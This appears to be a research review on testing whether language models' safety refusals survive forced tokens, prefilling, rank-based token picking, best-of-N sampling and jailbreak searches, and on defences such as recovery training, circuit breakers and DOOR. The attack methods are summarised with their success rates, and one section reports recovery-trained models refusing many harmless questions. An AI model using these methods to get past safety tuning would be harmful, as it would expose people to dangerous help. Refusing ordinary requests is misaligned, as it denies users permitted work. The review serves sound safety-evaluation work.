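Kamijo and colleagues propose using the test to audit refusals, but they ran no experiment on them. They would consider safety tuning robust if the model answers safely in another way when the software blocks its refusal tokens, and superficial if it immediately produces harmful content. The maths results don't show how refusals would hold up, because they measure whether a model can still do a task it is attempting, and "tuned" there refers to chat tuning in general.

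The existing software would also need a change. It detects the start of a word from a marker in the token, so it can miss the first token of the answer, where most refusals begin. An audit that skipped that token could make a model look robust without testing its most vulnerable point.

### How far refusing is ahead

Li and Liu (2025), in *Logit-Gap Steering*, measured the logit gap at exactly that first token. They collected the tokens with which models typically begin refusals and the tokens with which they begin to comply. The gap is the highest logit in the first list minus the highest in the second:

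gap = max z(refusal tokens) − max z(compliance tokens)

They computed the gap for all 520 AdvBench requests on untuned and tuned versions of three small models. The last column gives the tuned model's median gap as a probability ratio at a temperature of 1.

| Model | Median gap, untuned | Median gap, tuned | Top refusal token versus top compliance token, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | +1.5 | 4.5 times as likely |
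| Llama-3.2-1B | +0.8 | +12.7 | 330,000 times as likely |
| Gemma-2-2B | +2.4 | +14.8 | 2.7 million times as likely |

Tuning widened the gap on 97.5% to 99.8% of the requests, depending on the model. This is strong evidence that tuning changes the first choice, as the theory of shallow alignment predicts. Some of the widening may come from chat tuning in general, because the untuned models received a chat template they had not been trained to use.

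Measuring at the first token makes sense only if refusals start there. Li and Liu found that the first token of the greedy answer was on the refusal list for 92.1% to 98.8% of requests. Most of the other answers opened with a longer preamble, which a one-token measure can't capture.

The differences between families are much less reliable than the change within each model. Li and Liu warn against comparing gaps across tokenizers, since the lists must be built separately for each one. In their discussion, they describe the gap as largest in Qwen and smallest in Llama, the reverse of what these medians suggest.

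The gap is also specific to each prompt. Li and Liu searched for text that, when added to a request, would narrow the gap between refusal and compliance. Prompts that narrowed it more tended to succeed more often. The same pattern appeared with random additions and with a stock phrase of agreement, neither of which was chosen to narrow the gap, which suggests that the pattern doesn't simply reflect what they searched for.

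Computing the gap requires the model's full set of scores. An API that returns only the 20 most likely tokens may omit the best compliance token, especially if the model is very likely to refuse. Injected surprisal also can't be computed from such a list when the forced token isn't on it.

### How much a format forbids

The cost of a format at a single step depends only on Z, the share of the model's probability that the format allows. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show that masking changes the next-token distribution by exactly

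D_KL(q ‖ p) = log(1/Z)

where p is the distribution before masking and q the one after. The reason is simple. Every allowed token becomes 1/Z times as likely as before, so the logarithm of the ratio is the same for all of them, and so is its average. Over a whole answer the cost is the average, across the answers the format produces, of the sum of these terms. Reddy and colleagues call it the "projection tax".

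In one example, a model has to solve a short equation and return only the answer in JSON. It would naturally begin with a sentence, so it gives the required opening brace almost no probability. The total probability of the allowed tokens stays below 0.53 throughout. The model returns 27, although the right answer is 14.

The cost of forcing the same JSON format is much lower if the model first writes an unconstrained draft and keeps it in context, because the draft makes the required tokens more likely. The cost therefore depends on the context as well as the format. Drafting first also raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5% across six models and four test sets. This gain is weaker evidence that the cost itself causes mistakes, since writing a draft also lets the model reason before it fills in the JSON.

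A low allowed mass need not be harmful. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) prove in *Constrained Decoding* that masking cannot lower the probability of a correct answer that fits the format, if the prompt and reasoning are fixed. Masking divides that probability by each Z in turn, and no Z exceeds 1. If the format removes 90% of the probability along the way, the correct answer becomes ten times as likely. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful answer that fits the format. The allowed mass measures only how much probability the format removed, so judging harm also requires examining the answers that remain.

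The cost of forcing some text, in bits, doesn't measure how that text affects what the model writes next, which depends on the text's meaning. In *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, Le (2026) changed only the name of one JSON field, from a neutral word to an instruction to reason step by step. The software forced the name into the output in both cases. With the instruction, accuracy on GSM8K rose from 81.3% to 89.1% for Qwen2.5-7B but fell from 60.5% to 48.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

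Le's analysis also uses a general limit on how much a given cost can change the output. If two distributions over answers differ by a KL divergence of D, measured with natural logarithms, the probability of any outcome can differ by at most √(D/2). Masking with a total cost of 0.1 bits could therefore change the chance of a refusal by at most 19 percentage points. Above about 2.9 bits, the limit exceeds 100 points and no longer rules anything out.

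### How many tries a harmful answer takes

In the example, it takes 1,000 tries to get "Sure", but getting a harmful answer may take a different number. Suppose the model gives harmful help half the time after "Sure" and once in a thousand times after "I". Harmful answers that begin with "Sure" then make up 0.05% of all samples, and those that begin with "I" make up 0.09%. If we ignore other openings, most harmful answers would begin with "I", the usual refusal word, and it would take about 700 tries to get a harmful answer of either kind.

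Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this quantity directly. They define a request's elicitation probability as the chance that one sampled answer shows a given behaviour, such as providing usable instructions for making a dangerous substance. The inverse of this probability is the expected number of tries needed to get the behaviour once.

Sampling is the most direct way to estimate the probability of a harmful answer, but a one-in-a-million answer takes about a million samples to see once. Jones and colleagues therefore also used two measures that need no sampling. The first is the probability of a specific harmful answer written in advance. It is quick to compute, but they point out that it may not reflect the actual chance of useful instructions, which a model can word in many ways. The second is the probability of a key word in that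 answer, given the text before it. This measure applies to an attacker who can prefill everything up to the key word.

An average across requests can also mislead. If one request succeeds on 10% of tries and another on 0.1%, the average is about 5%, which suggests 20 tries. In fact, one needs 10 on average and the other 1,000. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, handle this by assuming that success probabilities vary across requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The success rate after N tries is then approximately

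1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

where Γ is the gamma function (which extends factorials to fractions), and α and β set the shape of the curve. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values the researchers used in a simulation, the average request succeeds on 9.1% of tries. If all requests were alike, 20 tries would succeed on 85% of them. With this much variation, the figure is about 52%, because many requests are far harder than average.

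The method used 100 tries per request to predict success rates at 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler estimate. A single number of tries for a whole model is therefore a poor summary unless it is reported with the spread across requests.

### Is there a harmful answer within reach?

A tester may also want to know whether any reasonably likely harmful answer exists, even if ordinary sampling hasn't produced one. Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) call this the jailbreak oracle problem in *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*. Their software searches the tree of possible answers for one that a judge considers harmful and whose probability exceeds a threshold.

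A fixed threshold would not work because longer answers are always less likely. If each token had a probability of 0.8, a 20-token answer would have a probability of about 1%, and a 200-token answer about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. Lin and colleagues therefore adjust the threshold for the number of tokens, n:

τ(n) = ε × L_n

L_n is the average probability of the first n tokens when the model answers in its usual way. The researchers estimate it from answers to harmless requests. The tester chooses ε, which sets how unlikely a harmful answer can be and still count. At ε = 1, the answer must be at least as likely as typical text of the same length, while at ε = 10⁻⁴ its total surprisal can be up to 13.3 bits higher than that of typical text.

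The search starts with ten ordinary samples. If none is harmful, it explores the most promising partial answers for up to ten minutes per request. On 128 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, it found harmful answers to 12.5% of them at ε = 1, 24.2% at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 31.3% at ε = 10⁻⁸. Ordinary sampling found harmful answers to 11.7% after processing as many tokens as the search did at ε = 10⁻⁴.

ε compares one exact answer with other exact answers. Lin and colleagues liken ε = 10⁻⁴ to a jailbreak that appears once in 10,000 answers, but a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. The total probability of all harmful answers could be much higher than the probability of any single one.

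The search can end in three ways: it finds a harmful answer, checks everything above the threshold without finding one, or runs out of time. Only the first is conclusive for the model as a whole, since the second depends on the threshold and the judge. At ε = 10⁻⁴, 69.5% of the searches on Llama-3.1-8B ran out of time and 24.2% found a harmful answer, so only about 6% finished without finding one. For the 70B version, which had fewer plausible tokens at each step, about 45% finished without finding one. A low discovery rate can therefore mean that a model is safe or that the search was too slow.

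The sampling method also strongly affects the discovery rate. When the researchers switched Llama-3.1-8B from top-p sampling to top-k, which always keeps a fixed number of tokens, the rate rose above 90%. In the invented example, top-p would remove "Sure", whereas top-k could keep it if k were large enough, even though the model's probabilities would be the same in both cases.

### Likely openings and useful ones

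An attacker who can change only the prompt has to get the model to produce the agreeable opening itself. The opening's total surprisal indicates how hard that will be, but not whether the model would go on to help. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) therefore selects openings that are already fairly likely given the request and that usually lead to a harmful answer when prefilled. It estimates how often they do so by sampling 25 continuations of each candidate.

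The criteria often conflict, because longer openings tend to succeed more often but are less likely. Zhu and colleagues combine them in a weighted sum:

score = 20 × log(success rate after prefilling) + log P(opening | request)

With a weight of 20, doubling the success rate makes up for an opening being 2²⁰, or about a million, times less likely. The researchers tuned this weight on separate data for their own attacks, and it isn't a general rule for weighing success against likelihood.

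One study gives good evidence that making an agreeable opening more likely is not enough for an attack to succeed. It ran an automated prompt search 800 times on four models, aiming for a standard opening that agrees and repeats the request, and labelled the answers by hand. As the opening became more likely, outright refusals became rarer. But the overall failure rate stayed above 80%, because the models more often stopped after the opening or gave off-topic or unrealistic answers. The failure rate was also high when the opening was prefilled, so that the models did not have to produce it themselves.

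Llama-3-8B's resistance to the standard opening made it look much safer than it was. The same search succeeded on 12.8% of requests with that opening and 54.6% with openings chosen by both criteria.

### Following the choice over time

The logit gap covers one step, but a model can lean towards refusing and then away from it as it writes. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, published in May, track a similar margin at every step:

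S_t = μ_compliance(t) − μ_refusal(t)

Each μ averages the ten highest logits among a fixed list of tokens associated with complying or refusing. The sign is the opposite of Li and Liu's, so a positive margin favours compliance. The researchers record the first step at which the margin drops below zero and call it the crossing time.

The tests covered four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three kinds of jailbreak prompt, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. Successful attacks usually crossed late or not at all. Crossing time distinguished successful from failed attacks with an AUC of 0.784, only slightly better than the 0.748 for a refusal-keyword check, and the confidence intervals overlap. However, the margin can give a warning within the first few tokens.

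Park and colleagues turned this into a stopping rule. If the margin has not dropped below zero within five tokens, the software halts the answer and substitutes a standard refusal. The average attack success rate fell from 39.6% to 13.1%, but the effect depended almost entirely on the kind of attack:

| Kind of jailbreak prompt | Success rate, no rule | Success rate, with rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fictional scenario | 57.9% | 3.3% |
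| Automatically searched suffix | 43.8% | 18.8% |
| Manipulation over several turns | 17.1% | 17.1% |

(These are averages over the four models.)

The rule stopped none of the ordinary harmless requests, but it stopped 46.0% of harmless requests written in the same format as an attack. A version that also checked the margin before the answer began stopped 12.6% of them. The result for ordinary requests is odd, since helpful answers should not lean towards refusal in their first five tokens. If the researchers applied the rule to those requests unchanged, the margin must have crossed below zero in every answer anyway. A crossing would then not always indicate a lean towards refusal. This could be because the token lists include fragments of longer phrases, some of them common in any text.

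Raw margins also differ between models, so Park and colleagues place successful attacks on a scale where 0 is the average for all harmful requests and 1 is the average for harmless requests in the same format. Under the fictional-scenario attack, Llama and Qwen had similar success rates, 55.0% and 58.3%, but Llama's successful answers averaged 0.84 on this scale while the model was writing, compared with 0.31 for Qwen's. This suggests that similar success rates can come from different patterns of resistance, although the Qwen result was not statistically distinguishable from no shift.

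Qwen is also the model where the margin works least well. In the other three models, the margin moved with the internal refusal direction as expected, but in Qwen the relationship reversed under two of the three attacks. All the attacks changed only the prompt, so the study doesn't show how the margin behaves when someone other than the model has written the first five tokens.

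## When do these cost measures mislead?

Injected surprisal, token rank and the logit gap measure how far someone pushed a model from its most likely tokens. Testers usually want to know how close the model is to giving harmful help. Even correctly computed values can mislead them, because these measures don't account for what the tokens mean or how the answer continues.

### Different words with the same meaning

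In the invented example, "I" has a probability of 0.90, "Sorry" 0.06 and "Sure" 0.001. Masking "I" adds 3.91 bits to the measured cost and produces "Sorry", which opens another refusal. A tester who repeatedly masks the top token could reach a large total just by making the model refuse in unusual words.

Compliance can also look rarer than it is when a measure counts only one of several synonyms. Suppose "Sure" and 19 other tokens each have a probability of 0.001 of opening a compliant answer. That is 9.97 bits for any one of them, but their combined probability is 0.02, or 5.64 bits. In 100 samples, the chance of seeing "Sure" at least once is about 10%, compared with about 87% for at least one of the 20.

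The logit gap has the same problem, because Li and Liu compare only the top token from each list. The gap here is 6.80, but it falls to ln(0.96/0.02), or 3.87, if we compare the total probabilities of refusing and complying.

In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) described this problem in multiple-choice tests. One question asks what someone who wants to be submerged in water should use, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A model may give most of its probability to "bathtub", which isn't an option, and so rank "puddle" above the right answer. They corrected for this by dividing each option's probability by its probability in a neutral context, so that an option doesn't lose just because its wording is rare. With the largest GPT-3 model, this raised accuracy on one science test from 33.2% to 58.0% but lowered it on another from 73.5% to 63.3%.

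For refusals, it is simpler to add up the probabilities of all the known openings, as Tian and colleagues (2026) do with 22 refusal openings in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*. The sum depends on which openings are listed. Longer openings separate refusal from compliance better than single tokens do, because a token such as "I" can begin either "I can't" or "I can".

An incomplete list of tokens can rank the options correctly but badly misstate the number of tries needed to get a compliant opening. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) gives a check for the ranking. If the total probability of the unlisted tokens is smaller than the gap between the top two options, synonyms can't change which option is most likely. In the example, the unlisted tokens share 0.039 and refusing leads complying by 0.959, so refusal stays ahead even if every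 unlisted token opens a compliant answer. But the probability of complying would then be 0.04, and a compliant opening would take 25 tries on average instead of 1,000.

### Uncertainty doesn't locate the decision

To push a model only where it matters, a tester must first find the decision points. One shortcut is to look for high-entropy positions, where the model spreads its probability over several tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), a paper on training models to reason, calls high-entropy tokens "forking tokens". *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also defines decision points by an entropy threshold.

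Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, had defined a forking token by its effect: swapping it for another token leads to a very different outcome. They searched for such tokens in GPT-3.5's answers to 30 questions from each of seven tasks:

1. They recorded one answer to the question, along with the likeliest alternatives at each token.
2. At every position, they tried each alternative with a probability of at least 5%, up to a maximum of ten.
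3. They sampled 30 continuations from each alternative and noted the final answers.
4. They used a statistical model to find positions where the mix of final answers changed abruptly.

The share of questions with at least one abrupt change ranged from 0% on a coin-flip task to 63% on a task about joining the last letters of names. Some of these forks came at obvious places, such as where the model named the wrong actress in a trivia answer, but others looked trivial. In one maths problem, the most likely final answer was $3,528 if the model opened a parenthesis and $504 if it wrote "by". The probability of the top token barely predicted whether a position was a fork.

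There is a limit to how much a likely token can change the outcome when the model chooses freely. The chance of a refusal before a token is an average over all the tokens that could come next. If the chosen token has probability p, then

P(refusal | this token) − P(refusal) = (1 − p) × [P(refusal | this token) − P(refusal | some other token)]

When the model writes a token that had probability p, the chance of a refusal changes by at most 1 − p. In the example, "I" has a probability of 0.9, so writing it changes the chance of a refusal by at most 10 percentage points. If any of the forks that Bigelow and colleagues found fell on nearly certain tokens, those forks were probably either noise or recorded a token or two away from their true position.

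Forcing removes this protection. For "Sure", p is 0.001, so the limit is 99.9 percentage points. A model can put nearly all its probability on one token at the position where forcing a different token would matter most. If each unnamed token in the example also has a probability of 0.001, the entropy of the first token is 0.78 bits, less than the 1 bit of an even choice between two synonyms. A search for high entropy would therefore rank the harmless choice between synonyms above the one that can decide whether the model refuses.

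The 5% cutoff would also have excluded "Sure". The cutoff suits a study of what GPT-3.5 might plausibly write by itself, but a refusal test has to include tokens that are much less likely.

Work on reasoning gives a mixed picture of how well entropy does as a guide:

- *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that most of the tokens a model uses to plan a solution have high entropy, but fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve planning. Most of the rest only vary the phrasing.
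- *Native Active Perception as Reasoning for Omni-Modal Understanding* (2026) looked at whole steps taken by an AI agent. Entropy was above the run's average at 79.2% of the steps identified as forks, and at or below it at the other 20.8%.
- *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?* (2026) identified tokens that a model can't reason without. On a set of maths problems, their importance had almost no correlation with entropy (below 0.07 in size).

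Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, propose a direct test of whether the token chosen at a position affects the answer. They point out that a model may give similar probabilities to "company" and "company's", which produces high entropy but rarely affects the answer. Their method takes the five highest-entropy positions in a response, substitutes up to three other tokens at each, and generates ten continuations from every substitute. A position counts as a fork if more than half the continuations from any one substitute end in a different answer.

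This removes the false alarms caused by synonyms. It still misses forks at low-entropy positions, because the five candidates are chosen by entropy. None of these studies tested refusals, but the same method would work with "refuses" and "gives harmful help" as the outcomes if the tester also tries low-entropy positions.

### Low probability, high rank

A harmful token can become very unlikely and still rank near the top of the model's candidates for the next token. In *Matching Ranks Over Probability Yields Truly Deep Safety Alignment* (2025, accepted at ICML 2026), Vega and Singh found this in models with recovery training, which learn from answers that start harmfully and then turn to a refusal. After a harmful opening, these models gave refusal tokens a high probability, so ordinary prefilling often ended in a refusal. But harmful tokens were still among the 20 most likely candidates.

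Rank-Assisted Prefilling starts with an ordinary prefilled opening. At each later step, the attacker picks a harmful token from the 20 most likely tokens and ignores refusal tokens, however likely they are. The attack extracted harmful content from the models despite their recovery training.

The usual training loss allows a shortcut that would produce this weakness. At each position, the loss is −log p(refusal token), which depends only on the probability of the token in the training example. Suppose that after a harmful opening, a model assigns 60% probability to one harmful continuation, 20% to another, 1% to a refusal word and 19% to everything else. Training then raises the refusal word to 99% and shrinks the other probabilities in proportion. The loss falls from 4.61 to 0.01, which looks like near-complete success. The main harmful continuation now has a probability of only 0.6%, but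 it is still the second most likely option.

Further training would hardly help. The gradient pushing down each of the other tokens' logits is as large as that token's probability, so it nearly vanishes once those tokens share only 1% of the probability. Injected surprisal would also make the training look effective, because forcing the main harmful continuation now takes 7.4 bits, up from zero.

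Vega and Singh therefore argue that training should match the ranks of tokens in the target distribution as well as their probabilities. Their method, PRESTO, adds a penalty on the model's attention to a harmful opening. A model that largely ignores the opening should rank the next tokens more like it would after seeing only the request, which it normally refuses. Kwon's attention experiment fits this idea, because blocking the forced opening made harmful answers much rarer.

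Across three open-weight models, PRESTO lowered the average StrongREJECT score under the rank-based attack by a factor of up to 4.7. This best-case ratio doesn't show how much harm remains, since a fall from 0.47 to 0.10 would give the same ratio as a fall from 0.047 to 0.010. StrongREJECT also gives low scores to useless text, so broken answers could account for some of the drop.

Whoever picks the tokens in this attack helps write the answer, so some of the harmful content could come from their knowledge rather than the model's. Each choice among 20 tokens can add as much as 4.3 bits of information, or about 860 bits over 200 tokens. Running the same selection on a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would show how much of the content comes from the chooser.

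### Equal masks are unequal doses

The same mask costs more bits in a model that concentrates its probability on fewer tokens, so one mask can be a stronger intervention in one model than in another. In three of the four families that Kamijo and colleagues studied, the tuned and untuned models differed in how concentrated their probability was. They also found that the cost grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of masked tokens, so masking eight tokens costs far less than eight times as many bits as masking one.

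Matching models by bits is better, but bits also depend on temperature. Injected surprisal is the difference between the two tokens' logits, divided by T × ln 2. Changing "I" to "Sorry" injects 3.91 bits at T = 1, 7.81 at T = 0.5 and 1.95 at T = 2, even though the model would write the same text at all three temperatures under greedy decoding.

Training could have the same effect as lowering the temperature. If it doubled every logit, every injected cost would double too, but the model's greedy answers would stay the same, with or without a mask by rank. A higher cost in bits may mean only that the model has become more confident about everything. To check this, a tester can measure the cost of similar masks on harmless requests. If that cost has risen just as much, the extra bits have little to do with safety.

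Numerical precision can also affect results. To save memory or time, researchers often run models with their parameters rounded to 4 bits. Kamijo and colleagues found that this rounding changed accuracy on maths problems by no more than seven percentage points in 47 of 50 comparisons. But with the top two tokens masked, the tuned Qwen2.5-14B solved 62% of problems at the normal 16-bit precision and 44% at 4-bit. An 8-bit version solved 58%, so the coarser rounding probably caused most of the drop. Two teams could therefore get different results from the same test on the same model just because they ran it at different precisions.

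### Totals, averages and what counts as a step

Total injected surprisal grows with the length of the answer, and masking changes the length by different amounts in different models. With the top eight tokens masked, tuned OLMo-2 and Gemma-3 wrote 2.4 to 2.9 times as much as normal on maths problems, while tuned Qwen2.5-7B wrote about 1.6 times as much. A model that writes at length to get around the mask therefore has a larger total than one that stops early. The 512-token limit holds the total down for some models, because their answers already reached it without masking and couldn't get any longer.

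An average per intervention corrects for length but can hide a single large push. Consider two answers with 50 interventions each:

| | Typical intervention | Largest intervention | Total | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.4 bits | 0.4 bits | 20 bits | 0.4 bits |
| Answer B | Almost 0 bits | 20 bits | 20 bits | 0.4 bits |

In answer A, every forced token was about three-quarters as likely as the preferred one. In answer B, one forced token was about a million times less likely than the preferred one, and the rest were almost as likely as the preferred ones. Answer B is much more like a prefilling attack, but neither the total nor the mean shows this difference.

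The number of steps also depends on the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. A word with a probability of 1 in 1,024 scores 10 bits if it is a single token. If another tokenizer splits it into two, the total is still 10 bits but the mean per token is 5. If the model's preferred word starts with the same token, nearly all of the 10 bits may come from the second token.

Rules that intervene only at the start of words would miss the first token of the answer. The rule in Decoding-Level Taboo can miss that token, as well as numerals and words attached to punctuation.

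### Whose cost?

Injected surprisal measures how unlikely a token is for the model, which may be unrelated to how hard the token is for an attacker to insert. A token with a one-in-a-billion probability has a surprisal of about 30 bits, but an attacker who can prefill the answer can type it directly. The most effective openings in the tests by Struppek and colleagues imitated a system message, which a chat model would presumably almost never write at the start of its own answer.

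The right measure depends on what the attacker can control:

| What the attacker can do | What the attack needs | Most relevant measure |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same request repeatedly | A harmful answer that turns up by chance | Expected number of tries |
| Change only the prompt | Wording that makes compliance more likely | Logit gap, or surprisal of the whole opening |
| Choose among the top 20 tokens | A usable harmful token at each step | Token rank |
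| Write the opening or apply any mask | A model that goes on to help | Share of harmful answers after forcing |

A large logit gap is some reassurance about a hosted model that accepts only prompts, but almost none about an open-weight model, because the attacker can bypass the gap.

A low cost can also mislead, because a model may easily depart from its usual opening and still refuse, as models often did in the sampling tests by Howard and colleagues. Tuned models also usually went back to refusing after the shortest harmful openings that Qi and colleagues forced. The cost of the first deviation measures how easily the wording changes, so a tester has to let the model finish its answer to learn whether the decision changes too.

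### Broken text can look safe

Heavy forcing can make a model look safe by making it unable to answer. Tuned Llama-3.1-8B failed nearly all its usual maths problems under the heaviest mask. In a refusal test under the same mask, it would probably give few useful harmful answers, regardless of its safety tuning. Kamijo and colleagues read 64 of the model's failures under the lightest mask and found mostly loops and unfinished answers, with few simple arithmetic errors.

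Enforcing an output format can cause the same kind of breakdown. Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, tested software that masks any token that would break the rules of the programming language TypeScript. The software was incomplete, so it also rejected some valid programs, such as those that use a function before defining it. This pushed models into unlikely text that sometimes never ended. At a temperature of 1, Gemma-2-2B ran out of tokens on 2.3% of problems and out of time on another 7.2%, while neither happened without the software.

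In another experiment, the researchers varied how much of a programming language's syntax the software accepted. On harmless programming tasks, an incomplete version cut the share of working programs by up to 97% compared with a complete one. If the requests had been for malicious code, an attack success rate would have wrongly counted the unfinished programs as evidence of the models' safety.

A model damaged by fine-tuning can seem safer than it was before. Tian and colleagues trained models on harmful examples and compared defences meant to preserve their refusals. On one set of harmful coding requests, the original Mistral-7B had an attack success rate of 53.0%. After harmful training with a defence called LISA, the rate was 35.4%, but the model also solved none of 164 ordinary programming problems because it kept repeating itself. One output began with an apology and an offer of help,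 then repeated the word "that" over and over.

Two other defences caused the same collapse on the programming problems as LISA, but attacks on those models still had success rates of 84.3% and 97.0% on the harmful requests. A model can evidently fail at one task and remain harmful at another, so the collapse does not show that LISA worked only by breaking the model. The judge identified empty, truncated, repetitive and unrelated answers before scoring the rest, but the success rate counts them all as failed attacks. Reporting these answers separately would show how much of LISA's apparent benefit came from refusals.

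Suppose that under some mask a model gives 20 harmful answers, 20 safe ones and 60 incoherent ones. The attack success rate is 20%, but half the coherent answers are harmful. Both figures are needed, because the first measures how often this particular attack works, and the second gives a rough indication of how often an attack that causes less incoherence might work. The second may mislead, though, because the requests that still get coherent answers may not be typical.

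### What a refusal test should report

A test of refusals under forcing should include enough detail for readers to separate these effects:

- the exact intervention, including whether it covers the first token, whether it selects tokens by rank or meaning, and the temperature, numerical precision and length limit;
- the number of interventions, their typical cost and the largest single cost, all measured under the unmodified model;
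- the total probability of the known refusing openings and of the known complying ones, with the rank of the likeliest complying token;
- the shares of safe, harmful and incoherent answers at several levels of cost, so that readers can compare models over the range where their costs overlap;
- the same shares without forcing, using the same number of tries;
- the model's performance on harmless tasks under the same forcing;
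- the access an attacker would need to repeat the intervention.

The judge should score the whole answer, since a model can start refusing late in the answer or give harmful help after an apology. When an answer opens with a refusal, Tian and colleagues score it on what follows. They also have the judge score each answer three times and keep the median. They checked half the answers by hand and agreed with all of the judge's decisions about whether an attack had succeeded.

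Finding the decision points costs the most. Bigelow and colleagues needed about a million tokens per answer analysed, which cost around $2 with GPT-3.5. They later found that 10 to 20 continuations per alternative gave nearly the same number of forks as 30, which would cut the cost by a third or more. At that price, a tester could map a few dozen refusals in detail and use cheaper measures for the rest.

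## Can refusals be made to persist?

Ordinary safety tuning includes almost no examples of a model refusing after it has begun a harmful answer, so the obvious remedy is to add some. Qi and colleagues tried this in 2024, calling the additions "safety recovery examples". Most later researchers have either built on their method or used it as a baseline.

### Training on recovery examples

Each example joins a harmful request x, the first k tokens of a harmful answer h, and a refusal r that cuts in mid-sentence. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 of these examples, mixed with harmless requests, to minimise

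α × E[−log π(r | x, h_≤k)] + (1 − α) × E[−log π(y′ | x′)]

The first term makes the refusal more likely after the harmful opening. It covers only the refusal's tokens, so the model isn't trained to write the opening itself. The second term pairs harmless requests x′ with the model's own earlier answers y′ to preserve its ordinary behaviour. The researchers set α to 0.2. They chose k at random from 1 to 100 in half the examples and set it to 0 in the rest, so that the model was still trained to refuse from the first token.

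| Attack | Success rate, original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 forced tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 forced tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 forced tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 forced tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Automatically searched suffix, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model lost little general quality. Its win rate against an older OpenAI model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

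Every forced opening in this test was shorter than the longest ones in training. In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) forced Gemma-2-9B to begin its responses with 500 tokens of harmful text. With recovery training, the model still refused 47% to 61% of requests, depending on the set, compared with at most 1.3% for the ordinary version. So the protection weakens as the forced text gets longer, but extends well past the lengths that Qi and colleagues trained on.

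This persistence is easier to lose through further training. After 50 steps of fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the recovery-trained model's refusal rate at a depth of 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. That matters for open-weight models, which people routinely fine-tune.

Recovery training often, but not always, makes a model refuse harmless requests. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, applied it to five chat models and asked each one 50 harmless questions from XSTest. The share answered fell from 72% to 30% for Llama-2-7B, from 98% to 26% for Llama-3-8B and from 98% to 40% for Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2-9B still answered all of them, but its safety improved little, with the average success rate of six prompt attacks falling only from 47.5% to 39.6%. For Qwen2.5-14B, that rate fell from 28.5% to 9.0%, and the model answered slightly more harmless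 questions than before.

### Circuit breakers and dual-objective training

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, are a training method that disrupts the internal states that lead to harmful text, so a harmful answer tends to turn into nonsense. In principle this should work wherever the harmful text begins, including after a forced opening, but researchers soon disagreed about whether it did.

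In later tests, circuit breakers gave partial protection. They weakened the schema attacks of Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, but much less when the researchers added a prompt jailbreak. In *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) found that circuit breakers reduced the success rate of ordinary prefilling attacks from 54.7% to 33.8%. By then, training directly on forced openings was the more promising approach, and Zhao, Cai and colleagues set out to improve the loss used for it.

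They started from a weakness in DPO. Let r_s be the refusal's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and r_h the same ratio for the harmful answer. DPO scales each training step by

w = r_h^β / (r_s^β + r_h^β)

which starts at 1/2. Suppose β is 0.5 and training has made the harmful answer 10,000 times less likely without changing the refusal. Then w is about 0.01, and learning has nearly stopped even though the refusal is no more likely than before. This can happen quickly, since a 100-token answer becomes 10,000 times less likely if each of its tokens loses about 9% of its probability.

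Dual-objective optimisation, which the researchers call DOOR, separates the two goals:

L = −log π(r | x, h_<k) − (2/β) log σ( −β log [π(h | x) / π_original(h | x)] )

The first term is recovery training. The second pushes down the harmful answer, and its progress no longer weakens the push towards refusing.

W-DOOR, a variant, weights each refusal token by (π*/π_original)^(1/τ), where π* is the token's probability under a model already trained with DPO, π_original is its probability under the original model, and τ is 5. A token 32 times as likely under the DPO-trained model as under the original gets a weight of 2, while one whose probability hasn't changed gets 1. In practice this favours words such as "cannot" that turn the answer from compliance to refusal.

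These are the attack success rates on Llama-3-8B:

| Training | Prefilling | Searched suffix | AutoDAN (evolved prompts) | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 54.7% | 30.7% | 19.8% | 52.1% |
| Circuit breakers | 33.8% | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.3% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 13.8% | 52.1% |
| Recovery examples | 7.1% | 14.3% | 13.6% | 51.1% |
| DOOR | 5.5% | 9.3% | 9.5% | 48.9% |
| W-DOOR | 3.4% | 9.3% | 8.8% | 44.7% |

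Recovery examples account for most of the gain against prefilling. Adding the second objective and the weights roughly halves the remaining attack success rate, and on Gemma-2-2B it reduced the rate from 1.0% to 0.5%.

Of these defences, circuit breakers did worst against prefilling but best against all three prompt attacks. The comparison isn't quite even, because Zhao and colleagues used a published circuit-breaker model but trained the others on requests from the same benchmark as the prefilling test, using the same kind of opening as the test. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with their conclusion that resistance to prefilling is a reliable sign of general robustness.

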